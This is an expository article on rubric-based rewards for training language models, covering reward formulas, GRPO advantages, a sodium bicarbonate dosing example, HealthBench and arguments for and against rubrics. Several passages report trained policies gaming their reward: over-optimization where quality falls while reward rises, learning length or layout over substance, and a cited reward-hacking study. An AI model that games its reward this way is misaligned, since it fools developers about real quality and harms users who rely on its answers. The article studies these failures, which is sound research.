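# Rubric and checklist rewards for training language models on open-ended tasks

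## How a list of criteria becomes a training reward

A rubric is a set of criteria, usually weighted, for judging an answer to a prompt. A rubric made up only of yes/no questions is called a checklist. Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics to train language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to one prompt. Another language model, called the grader (or judge or verifier), checks each answer against criteria specific to that prompt, and a formula combines its verdicts into a single number, the rubric reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

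Developers use rubric rewards in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. They use them mainly for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, explanations, reports and fiction, where the hard part is getting a trustworthy reward.

### Answers without an automatic check

For some tasks, a reward is easy to compute. A program can compare the last line of a mathematics solution with the known result, or run a piece of code against its tests, and return 1 or 0. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits such verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, partly because a fixed rule is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned score. But the rule needs a clean label to compare against. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic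 goldfish, written by two different chatbots. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no right answer that a program could look up.

Much of what people ask an assistant falls between those two cases. A question about a drug dose has wrong answers, some dangerous, but two good answers may be worded very differently. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, so they mark down a good answer that uses different words. Wolfe notes that these metrics tend to correlate poorly with human preferences.

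The usual remedy has been to learn the reward from people's choices. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a separate model, the preference reward model, to a large collection of such pairs. The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and takes the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

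$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for the whole answer. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into the probability that the chosen answer is preferred. This probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 0.88 when it leads by two.

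The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect. A score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores; an answer that scores 3 would probably beat an answer to the same prompt that scores 2. The model learns whichever features of the text best predict the annotators' choices. These may be accuracy, length or layout, because the label records which answer won but not why.

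Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from the same pairs but skips the separate reward model. Lambert gives the derivation. Suppose training seeks the highest reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The policy $\pi_\theta$ can therefore stand in for the reward model. Write $h(y)=\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ for the reward that the policy implies. The loss for one pair is then

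$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(h(y_c)-h(y_r)\big).$$

The DPO loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen answer $y_c$, relative to the starting model, more than that of the rejected answer $y_r$. DPO takes less compute because it samples no new answers during training. A developer can use a rubric to create the training pairs by scoring a batch of answers, then marking a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected. The basic loss gives every pair the same weight, however far apart the two rubric scores were.

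### From prompt to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that later papers build on. A capable language model reads a prompt and a reference answer, which comes from an expert or a stronger model, and writes a rubric. The model is instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, one sentence stating exactly what to look for, and a weight. Each criterion must make sense on its own, so that a grader can decide whether a response meets it without outside knowledge. The paper's two training sets, one in medicine and one in science, each contain about 20,000 prompts.

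The instructions for medicine also sort the criteria into four categories. Essential criteria have a weight of 5 and cover facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid. Important criteria have a weight of 3 or 4, and optional criteria have a weight of 1 or 2. Pitfall criteria have a weight of -1 or -2 and cover mistakes and omissions that are common for the question. The medical set, RaR-Medicine, contains about 155,000 criteria, of which about 13% are pitfalls.

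All of these criteria are instance-specific. A fixed list applies to every prompt, so its items cannot mention details specific to one prompt, such as a dose. The fixed list that Gunjal and colleagues used for comparison had four items, which covered correctness, completeness, concision and practical use.

Once the rubric exists, the policy answers the prompt several times (16 times in these experiments) and the grader goes to work. In explicit aggregation it takes the criteria one at a time and returns 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, write it as

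$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $z_j$ the verdict on it. The division puts long and short rubrics on one scale. An answer that meets every positive criterion and falls into no pitfall scores 1, while an answer that manages only the pitfalls scores below 0.

Papers differ on the denominator. The formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* divides by the sum of all weights, including negative ones, which would let a perfect answer score slightly above 1. In the experiments with explicit aggregation, the researchers prevented this by wording each pitfall as something the answer avoids and replacing the numerical weights with one positive value per category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria.

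In implicit aggregation, the grader weighs the criteria itself. The grader reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric with its category labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Its instructions are to consider the criteria "holistically". It works like an overall-score judge, a model that rates a whole answer without criteria, except that its prompt includes a rubric. Implicit aggregation takes much less computation. For a rubric of seven criteria and 16 sampled answers, explicit aggregation requires 112 verdicts, while implicit aggregation requires 16 ratings. However, developers can't see how much any one criterion counted. Gunjal and colleagues say the choice depends on the application, because fixed weights are easier to interpret and control but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

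A verifiable reward is a special case of this scheme, with a single criterion of weight 1. A program compares the final answer with the known one, so the weighted sum is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Verifiable rewards are reliable because a program applies the criterion. When a language model judges whether an explanation is adequate, the reward has the same form but no comparable guarantee of reliability.

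### A worked example

One question in RaR-Medicine is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. He weighs 65 kg and has a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of -40 mEq/L (milliequivalents per litre, a unit of ionic charge). In the reference answer, a standard formula gives $40\times 65\times 0.3=780$ mEq, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection can harm the patient.

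The table below applies the dataset's rubric for this question, in shortened wording, to four invented answers. Answer A is competent but leaves out some of the patient's values. Answer B does the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer C is complete. Answer D only restates the patient's values and gives the safe dose, with no calculation, explanation or warning.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
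|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the adjusted dose | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis that calls for caution | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
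| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 | 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Pitfall: does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | -1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 17/22 | 9/22 | 22/22 | 7/22 |

The positive weights add up to 22, which is the denominator. The last criterion is a pitfall that an answer meets when the warning is missing, so "yes" is the bad verdict. A grader that treats "met" as "good" will get this criterion backwards.

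The weighted sum ranks B above D, even though B recommends more than five times the reference dose and D recommends the right one. Under the rubric-writing instructions, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce that rule, so B makes up for the wrong dose with points for its formula and its use of the patient's data. The category values from the experiments produce the same order, with B at 2.0 and D at 1.7 out of 5.3. Implicit aggregation could rank D above B if the grader treats the dangerous dose as decisive.

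### The update

The rewards now have to change the policy. Most of the experiments on rubric rewards described so far use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which came from the DeepSeekMath project. Its central idea is to judge each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r+\delta},$$

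where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $s_r$ its standard deviation, and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Earlier methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trained an additional model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average in its place and saves the memory.

In the example the mean is 13.75/22 and the standard deviation about 6.06/22. The advantages come out as follows:

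- A: +0.54
- B: -0.78
- C: +1.36
- D: -1.11

Training then makes the words of A and C more likely and those of B and D less likely, in proportion to these numbers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the updated policy and under the policy that wrote the answer, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big).$$

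The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has shifted by the fraction $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. Standard versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

All tokens in an answer share one advantage. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the update does not attribute the reward to individual criteria. The rubric may mark B's calculation right and its dose wrong, but training lowers the probability of both. If the model keeps using B's formula, it is because A and C also contain it and training makes those answers more likely. The detail in a rubric affects the policy only through comparisons between whole answers, over many prompts.

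Using 22 or 21 as the denominator gives the same advantages, because the choice rescales the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor. A criterion that all four answers meet also has no effect on the advantages, since it adds the same amount to each score. Researchers call such a criterion saturated, and grading it takes time without helping to train the model. If all four answers earn identical rewards, every advantage is zero and the prompt does not help improve the policy.

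*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, notes that group-relative advantages also depend on how one computes the standard deviation. The numbers above come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by 4, the size of the group. Dividing by 3, as statisticians do for a sample, would shrink the advantages to +0.46, -0.68, +1.18 and -0.97.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. Suppose three answers meet every positive criterion but omit the warning about overcorrection, scoring 21/22 each, and a fourth includes it and scores 22/22. The fourth answer then receives an advantage of +1.73, more than C earned in the original group, where it led the next-best answer by five points. That one-point difference determines everything the policy learns from the prompt, and a grading error of the same size would have the same effect. A variant named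 Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. Lambert explains that this reduces the influence of some hard prompts, where only one or two samples succeed and the policy may have the most to learn. Without the division, the rubric score's denominator also matters again, because it sets how strongly each prompt influences training relative to the others.

Grading errors also affect the advantages. The fourth criterion in the table requires an answer to show the steps to 780 mEq and then note the lower dose. B does only one of these, so a strict grader gives it 0. If a lenient grader gives it 1 instead, B's score rises from 9/22 to 12/22. This changes the mean and standard deviation, so all four advantages change.

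| Answer | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.54 | +0.45 |
| B | -0.78 | -0.45 |
| C | +1.36 | +1.34 |
| D | -1.11 | -1.34 |

One generous verdict cuts the penalty on the answer with the dangerous dose by more than 40%. It also increases the penalty on D, although D's text and score have not changed.

### Forerunners

The first written criteria used in training language models were fixed principles. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic gave a model a principle drawn at random from a written list, the constitution, and asked it which of two answers better followed that principle. Anthropic then trained a preference reward model on the resulting pairs. In the same year, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used rules to help human raters judge the dialogue agent Sparrow more accurately. Both projects used one list for all prompts. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) used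 yes/no propositions about an answer in safety training, and TICK, an evaluation method from the same year, used a separate checklist for each instruction. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes both as "atomic" rubrics, in which the evaluator decides whether a criterion is met, not to what degree. It traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement, where it could also mean a single overall grade or a set of graded dimensions. According to Lambert, developers who wanted to extend the success of verifiable rewards to other kinds of task adopted rubrics as a near substitute from late 2024 onwards. Wolfe doubts that any one paper deserves the credit, since prompts for model judges had been growing more detailed for years.

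### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric rewards comes from one medical test, HealthBench. OpenAI published it in May 2025, before *Rubrics as Rewards* appeared, to evaluate models, not to train them. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Most of the conversations come from language models and were filtered for quality, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the responses. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists the rubrics' seven themes: referring emergencies, asking for missing context, handling uncertainty, working with health data, global health, the depth of the answer, and its fit to the reader's level of expertise.

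The score is based on the weighted sum already described. Each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points, and the grader decides separately whether the answer meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes how to add up the points for the criteria the answer meets, divide by the highest positive total available, and average over the conversations. Each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. A single conversation can score below zero, but the final average is clipped to between 0 and 1. A policy trained with explicit aggregation is therefore tested with nearly the same formula, but with physicians' criteria instead of a model's.

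HealthBench has the same weakness that put B ahead of D, because points for one strength can offset the lack of another and no minimum applies. *ClinConsensus* sets a minimum. Each of its cases has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 earns no credit.

Length also complicates scoring, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. HealthBench Professional, a later test in the same family, introduced a correction for length, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies it to HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult cases. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Hard, each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.84 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The medical model KMed-31B, whose answers run to about 4,100 characters, scores 25.25 after the correction, against 41.21 for OpenAI's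 GPT-5.6-sol, which writes about 1,700. Reversing the correction puts KMed-31B ahead, by roughly 42 to 39.

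## The case for scoring by explicit criteria

Despite problems with scoring, many researchers believe that rubric rewards improve on preference reward models for open-ended tasks. They argue that a grader answers narrow questions more reliably than it rates whole answers, and that preference reward models learn surface features such as length. They add that errors in scoring the best answers do the most damage, and that people can read and correct written criteria.

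### Narrow questions and cheaper graders

A grader rating an answer about sodium bicarbonate from 1 to 10 has to know the right dose, decide what else a good answer needs and choose how much weight to give each part. Checking whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq over four hours mostly requires reading it, because the rubric's author has already done the medical work. A smaller and cheaper grader may therefore be good enough, which matters because explicit aggregation needs a separate verdict on every criterion. Ordinary code can check some of the narrowest criteria. Chen and colleagues cite Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, a 2025 method that combines a model's verdicts with programmatic checks.

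*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) adds a statistical argument. Suppose the grader's error on each criterion is random, has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of its other errors. If criterion $j$ carries a share $\alpha_j$ of the total weight, the error in the reward has variance

$$\sigma^2\sum_j \alpha_j^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j\alpha_j^2}.$$

With equal weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of criteria. The six positive criteria in the sodium bicarbonate rubric have unequal weights, so $M_{\text{eff}} = 22^2/88 = 5.5$, and averaging removes more than four fifths of the error variance.

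Averaging over criteria reduces grading noise less when the errors are correlated. This can happen because one grader reads the same answer for every criterion, and a confident tone may sway several verdicts at once. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average error over $M$ equally weighted criteria has variance $\sigma^2[1/M+(1-1/M)\rho]$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ no matter how many criteria are added. For six criteria and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is $0.42\sigma^2$, compared with $0.17\sigma^2$ if the errors were independent.

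*Rubric-Grounded RL* also lists partial credit as an advantage of rubrics. A pass/fail check gives only two reward levels, while a rubric can score an answer that meets one of three criteria above an answer that meets none. This helps early in training, when most answers are flawed. Partial credit is an advantage over verifiable rewards but not over preference reward models, which already give continuous scores.

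Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help small graders. They took 4,203 HealthBench prompts, each with an ideal answer approved by clinicians. OpenAI's o3 wrote a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with general advice. People then checked that each new version was objectively worse but still coherent. Graders with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's o3-mini, rated every answer from 1 to 10, and a grader got a pair right if it rated the ideal answer higher.

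Grader models of every size tested were more accurate with a rubric than without one. The smallest gained the most, which narrowed their gap with the largest. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less. The paper shows these accuracies in a chart but doesn't give exact values.

The researchers then used four graders to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without rubrics. The resulting policies scored as follows.

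| Grader | With rubric | Without rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.279 | 0.253 | +0.026 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 0.262 | 0.254 | +0.008 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 0.250 | 0.249 | +0.001 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 0.267 | 0.220 | +0.047 |

Policies trained with rubrics scored 0.250 to 0.279, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for those trained without them. With rubrics, the policy trained using the smallest grader rose from worst to second best. But the 14B grader gained almost nothing, and the 7B grader produced a better policy than either of the larger graders in its family. The table has no error margins, and the irregular ordering suggests that some of the differences are due to chance. Gunjal and colleagues also see greater consistency in the rubric scores, but the spread is only slightly smaller, at 0.029 with rubrics and 0.034 without.

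More importantly, the study doesn't test yes/no questions, because the grader in the rubric condition still gave one overall rating, a method called implicit aggregation. The results therefore show that a list of criteria helps a grader that gives an overall score. Scale AI, whose researchers ran the study, reports that this method was consistently more effective than adding up separate verdicts. Some of the benefit may also come from the reference answer, since a rubric based on it tells a grader with little medical knowledge what to look for.

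Results from an earlier evaluation method, *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), support that explanation. Each grader wrote its own criteria for a prompt before judging the answers. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 81.1% for GPT-3.5, from 88.4% to 89.9% for GPT-4 and from 88.5% to 93.3% for GPT-4o. The strongest grader gained the most here, so a weaker grader may need criteria from a more capable author.

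### Surface features

If annotators like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, a preference reward model can predict many of the annotators' choices from length alone. A policy trained on that reward then learns to write long answers, whether or not the extra length adds anything useful. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A policy whose reward favours bullet points produces a tidy outline with little analysis. A criterion such as "explains how the Napoleonic Code shaped later legal systems" would give the outline no credit for its layout.

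Gunjal and colleagues make the same criticism of preference reward models, but they cite older studies and don't test it. *CARMO* offers a theorem that compares two linear models of quality with the same number of features and concludes that a model with only relevant features predicts better than one with some irrelevant features. As stated, this is not always true. A model with one feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with quality and one useless feature predicts far better than a model with two independent features that each have a correlation of 0.1. The theorem also assumes that explicit criteria are the relevant features, which is the point in dispute.

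Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Chasing the Tail*. They collected a pair of answers to each of 5,000 medical prompts from Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy they planned to train, and a second set of pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter preference reward models on these choices.

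They then trained the policy with GRPO and measured its HealthBench score and its win rate, the share of 1,000 new prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. With only the policy's own pairs, the win rate was 26.8% and the HealthBench score was 0.3036. Adding the stronger model's pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but barely changed the HealthBench score, which was 0.3032.

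Zhang and colleagues infer that the extra pairs taught the reward model to favour superficial features that a model judge also favours. This is plausible, but they report no measurement of length or layout. GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the reward model may simply have learned GPT-4.1's preferences more accurately, including some that HealthBench does not cover. Rubrics can have the same problem, because criteria that reward inclusion can favour long answers, as the length correction for HealthBench shows.

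### Errors among the best answers

Every trained reward is an imperfect substitute for real quality. As training raises the policy's score, the policy produces more answers that the reward overrates, and eventually quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. *Chasing the Tail* presents a theory of which reward errors cause it.

Let $r^*$ be the true quality of an answer, and let the reward be $r=f(r^*)$, where $f$ describes the errors. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Zhang and colleagues measure quality by rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that $f$ only rearranges these ranks. The chance that the trained policy beats a random answer from the starting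 model is then

$$W=\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv},$$

where $q$ is the inverse of $f$, so that $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that earn the reward $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight those answers carry. The amount of drift depends on $\beta$ but not on $f$, so the formula compares different errors at the same drift. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives high-scoring answers most of the influence. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth carries 63% of the total weight and the bottom half only 0.7%.

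For that value of $\beta$, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90.0%. Reversing the reward's ranking of the bottom half of answers lowers the win rate only to 89.8%, but reversing its ranking of the top half lowers it to 59.5%. With the top half reversed, over-optimization occurs as the penalty weakens and the policy drifts further: the win rate first climbs to about 63% and then falls towards 50%, while the reward keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best answers accurately is enough to guide training. They calculate that if the reward orders the top 40% correctly, the win rate is close to the optimum even in the worst case.

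The theory has two important limits. In it, the reward depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always score the same. This excludes rewards that favour length regardless of quality, the fault discussed in the previous argument. The theory also applies to any reward and gives rubrics no special advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics can be especially weak at distinguishing among the best answers, because an excellent answer and a merely great one may meet all the same criteria.

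Their remedy is to write better criteria by comparing very good answers. The starting model rarely produces such answers, so they take them from stronger models. A preference reward model may learn those models' stylistic habits, whereas a rubric, they argue, transfers only what its criteria name. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric of yes/no criteria from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3.
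2. A grader scores a pool of answers with the current rubric, and the two highest scorers form a pair.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the pair and the rubric, identifies what distinguishes the two answers, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

One prompt describes a girl with pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a dangerous clot in a vein behind the eye, and each scores 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. The refined rubric adds criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. Only one answer meets them, and it scores 25 out of 27 while the other scores 22.

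For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They varied which models wrote the answers used for the refinements. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pool from 16 leading models. The table shows the medical results, with the preference reward models as baselines.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
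|---|---|---|
| Preference model, policy's own pairs | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Preference model, stronger model's pairs | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Preference model, both sets | 30.7% | 0.3032 |
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 0.3004 |
| Rubric refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.2912 |
| Rubric refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.3163 |
| Rubric refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.3348 |
| Rubric refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.3513 |

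The initial rubrics did no better than a preference reward model trained on the policy's own answers, and their win rate was five points lower. Rubrics came out ahead only after refinement, when the best version beat the strongest preference model by 3.7 points in win rate and about 0.05 on HealthBench. The HealthBench lead is more persuasive because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, whereas GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rate.

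The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rubric format. The best rubrics drew on answers from 16 models, but none of the preference reward models in the experiment were trained on that pool. The preference models were also small and trained on at most about 10,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have successfully trained preference models on up to 20 million samples, and argue that rubrics are more useful where data is scarce, as in healthcare.

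The researchers also trained on two sets of general prompts, but without preference-model baselines. Refining the rubrics with great and diverse pairs raised the win rate from 31.3% to 39.7% on the first set and from 29.7% to 35.1% on the second. They removed creative writing from the first set and kept prompts with an objectively better answer, so that set's result offers little evidence about fiction or poetry.

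Longer medical training runs showed over-optimization directly. With initial rubrics, or rubrics refined with a single pair, the win rate peaked early and fell sharply after about 60 steps. With rubrics refined using four great and diverse pairs, the decline began after roughly 160 steps, so this refinement delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. The training reward rose similarly in all these runs, so it could not be used to detect the decline. The runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so they don't show whether preference reward models fail sooner.

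To check the explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured how often rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, counting ties as errors. Using four great pairs raised agreement from 40.3% to 49.2% on strong answers but only from 66.2% to 68.9% on weak ones, which fits the theory. However, adding diversity produced the best policy even though it slightly lowered agreement on strong answers, to 47.9%. This does not fit the theory, because it means that accuracy on strong answers, at least by this measure, was not the only thing that improved training.

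### Criteria that people can read and edit

A preference reward model stores its standards in billions of numerical parameters. If it overrates long answers, developers can collect new comparisons and retrain it, but they can't find the rule responsible and delete it. A rubric is a short text that a physician or lawyer can correct. In the sodium bicarbonate example, raising the weight of the dose criterion from 5 to 8 would move answer D, which gives the safe dose, ahead of answer B by 10 points to 9. Scale AI describes the human in such training as "an expert architect of the evaluation criteria" instead of a labeller of preferences.

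*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on expert-written rubrics, describes faults that rubric authors can look for. A rubric can give partial credit to a confidently wrong answer, as with answer B. A criterion can reward particular phrases instead of what the user needs, and an ambiguous criterion adds noise to the grader's verdicts. For a request to "improve my Spanish", for example, a rubric that takes the words at face value rewards lists of beginner vocabulary even if the context calls for something else, and training then teaches the policy to ignore context. To prevent this, the rubric authors read several model responses and restate what the user wants and why before they write any criteria.

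Experts can also disagree about how narrow a criterion should be. *Chasing the Tail* instructs the rubric writer to split most criteria that contain "and", so a criterion that requires both the name of the first U.S. president and his number of terms becomes two. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* warns that splitting criteria this literally weakens the signal, and recommends using the smallest unit that is still meaningful. This qualifies the first argument, since the criterion that is easiest to grade may not be the most useful for training.

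The size of the datasets limits how much people can inspect. At ten seconds per criterion, reading the RaR-Medicine rubrics once would take about 430 hours. Implicit aggregation, which Gunjal and colleagues found more effective, is also harder to audit.

Standard GRPO uses only the combined rubric score, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* accordingly describes its method as "scalar RL". The separate verdicts on each criterion are therefore useful mainly to developers, who can see which criteria the policy keeps failing. Scale AI nonetheless says that rubrics help models learn why a response is good, and Chen and colleagues contrast a single score with rubric rewards that preserve feedback on each dimension.

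### The CARMO impossibility theorem

Some advocates also claim a mathematical proof that learned scores must fail. It comes from Gupta and colleagues, who consider any finite list of criteria $c_1,\dots,c_n$, each of which assigns a number to every pair of prompt and answer. They prove that some true reward $R$ exists which varies from answer to answer and yet satisfies

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,c_j)=0\quad\text{for every criterion } c_j.$$

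Therefore, no weighted sum of the criteria predicts $R$ with a smaller mean squared error than a constant guess. The proof treats criteria and rewards as vectors, which are perpendicular when their covariance is zero. A finite list of criteria spans only finitely many dimensions, so if the space of possible rewards has more, some reward is perpendicular to every criterion on the list.

For example, one prompt might ask for an essay and another for a date, each with a long answer and a short answer, all equally common. Users want a long essay and a short reply about the date, so those two answers are worth +1 and the other two -1. A fixed criterion that rewards length has zero correlation with this reward, because long and short answers are both worth 0 on average. Criteria that vary with the prompt, rewarding length for the essay and brevity for the date, match it perfectly.

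The theorem does not show that scalar reward models are structurally inadequate, although Chen and colleagues cite it as mathematical confirmation that they are. It concerns linear combinations of a fixed list of criteria, whereas a preference reward model scores the answer in light of the prompt, so it can learn to favour long answers when the prompt asks for an essay and short ones when it asks for a date. Elsewhere in their survey, they cite the result as a limitation of fixed rubrics, which is closer to what Gupta and colleagues argue.

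At most, the theorem illustrates the narrower claim that criteria should vary with the prompt, but it does not prove it. Once developers have written a rubric for every prompt, the resulting reward is also a fixed function of prompt and answer. The theorem therefore applies with that function as $c_1$, and there is a true reward that the function does not capture at all. In the example, if users wanted long answers to both prompts, the varying criteria would have zero correlation with the true reward, and the fixed length criterion would be perfect.

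Gupta and colleagues conjecture informally that a system can escape the failures their theorems describe by generating new criteria as tasks change. The system would then have to work out what each new task rewards, which is the hard part. Gupta and colleagues also caution that their theorems give insight into possible failures and do not refute other methods' performance in real settings. Experimental results from Gunjal and colleagues better support varying the criteria with the prompt. In their medical training, rubrics written for each prompt produced better policies than a fixed list.

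## The case for overall and comparative judgment

Critics of rubric rewards doubt that a rubric's author can list what makes an answer good before seeing the answers, even when the rubric is written for a single prompt. They argue that experts are better at recognising good work than at listing what makes it good, that a grader with a list overlooks whatever is not on it, and that good answers are hard to tell apart when they are scored separately. They propose judging each answer as a whole or comparing answers directly.

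### What a list leaves out

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) traces the argument about expertise to education research. On this view, experienced assessors rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words. A senior lawyer may see at once that a brief is persuasive. The lawyer might offer "answers the opponent's strongest argument" as a criterion, but an unpersuasive brief can do that too. Splitting the judgment into criteria may not make it more objective, because education researchers have documented halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score on every criterion.

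A list can also lead a grader to miss serious faults. Suppose an answer to the sodium bicarbonate question meets every positive criterion and avoids the pitfall, but also recommends a second drug that would harm the patient. With explicit aggregation it still scores 22/22, because no criterion mentions the drug. Training can make this problem worse, because the policy earns no reward for qualities that the list omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the final trained model won comparisons on completeness but lost them on overall quality.

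The opposite error is to mark down a good answer that the rubric's author did not foresee. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal exam answers, Nagl (2026) notes that German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution wrong because it departs from the model solution. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on such solutions.

Part of the argument about resolution is that different sets of verdicts can add up to the same score. Seven yes/no criteria can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, but the weights in the sodium bicarbonate rubric allow at most 24 different scores. Answer A scored 17/22 because it left out two minor items. An answer that failed only the safe-dose criterion would also score 17/22, and GRPO would treat the two as equally good.

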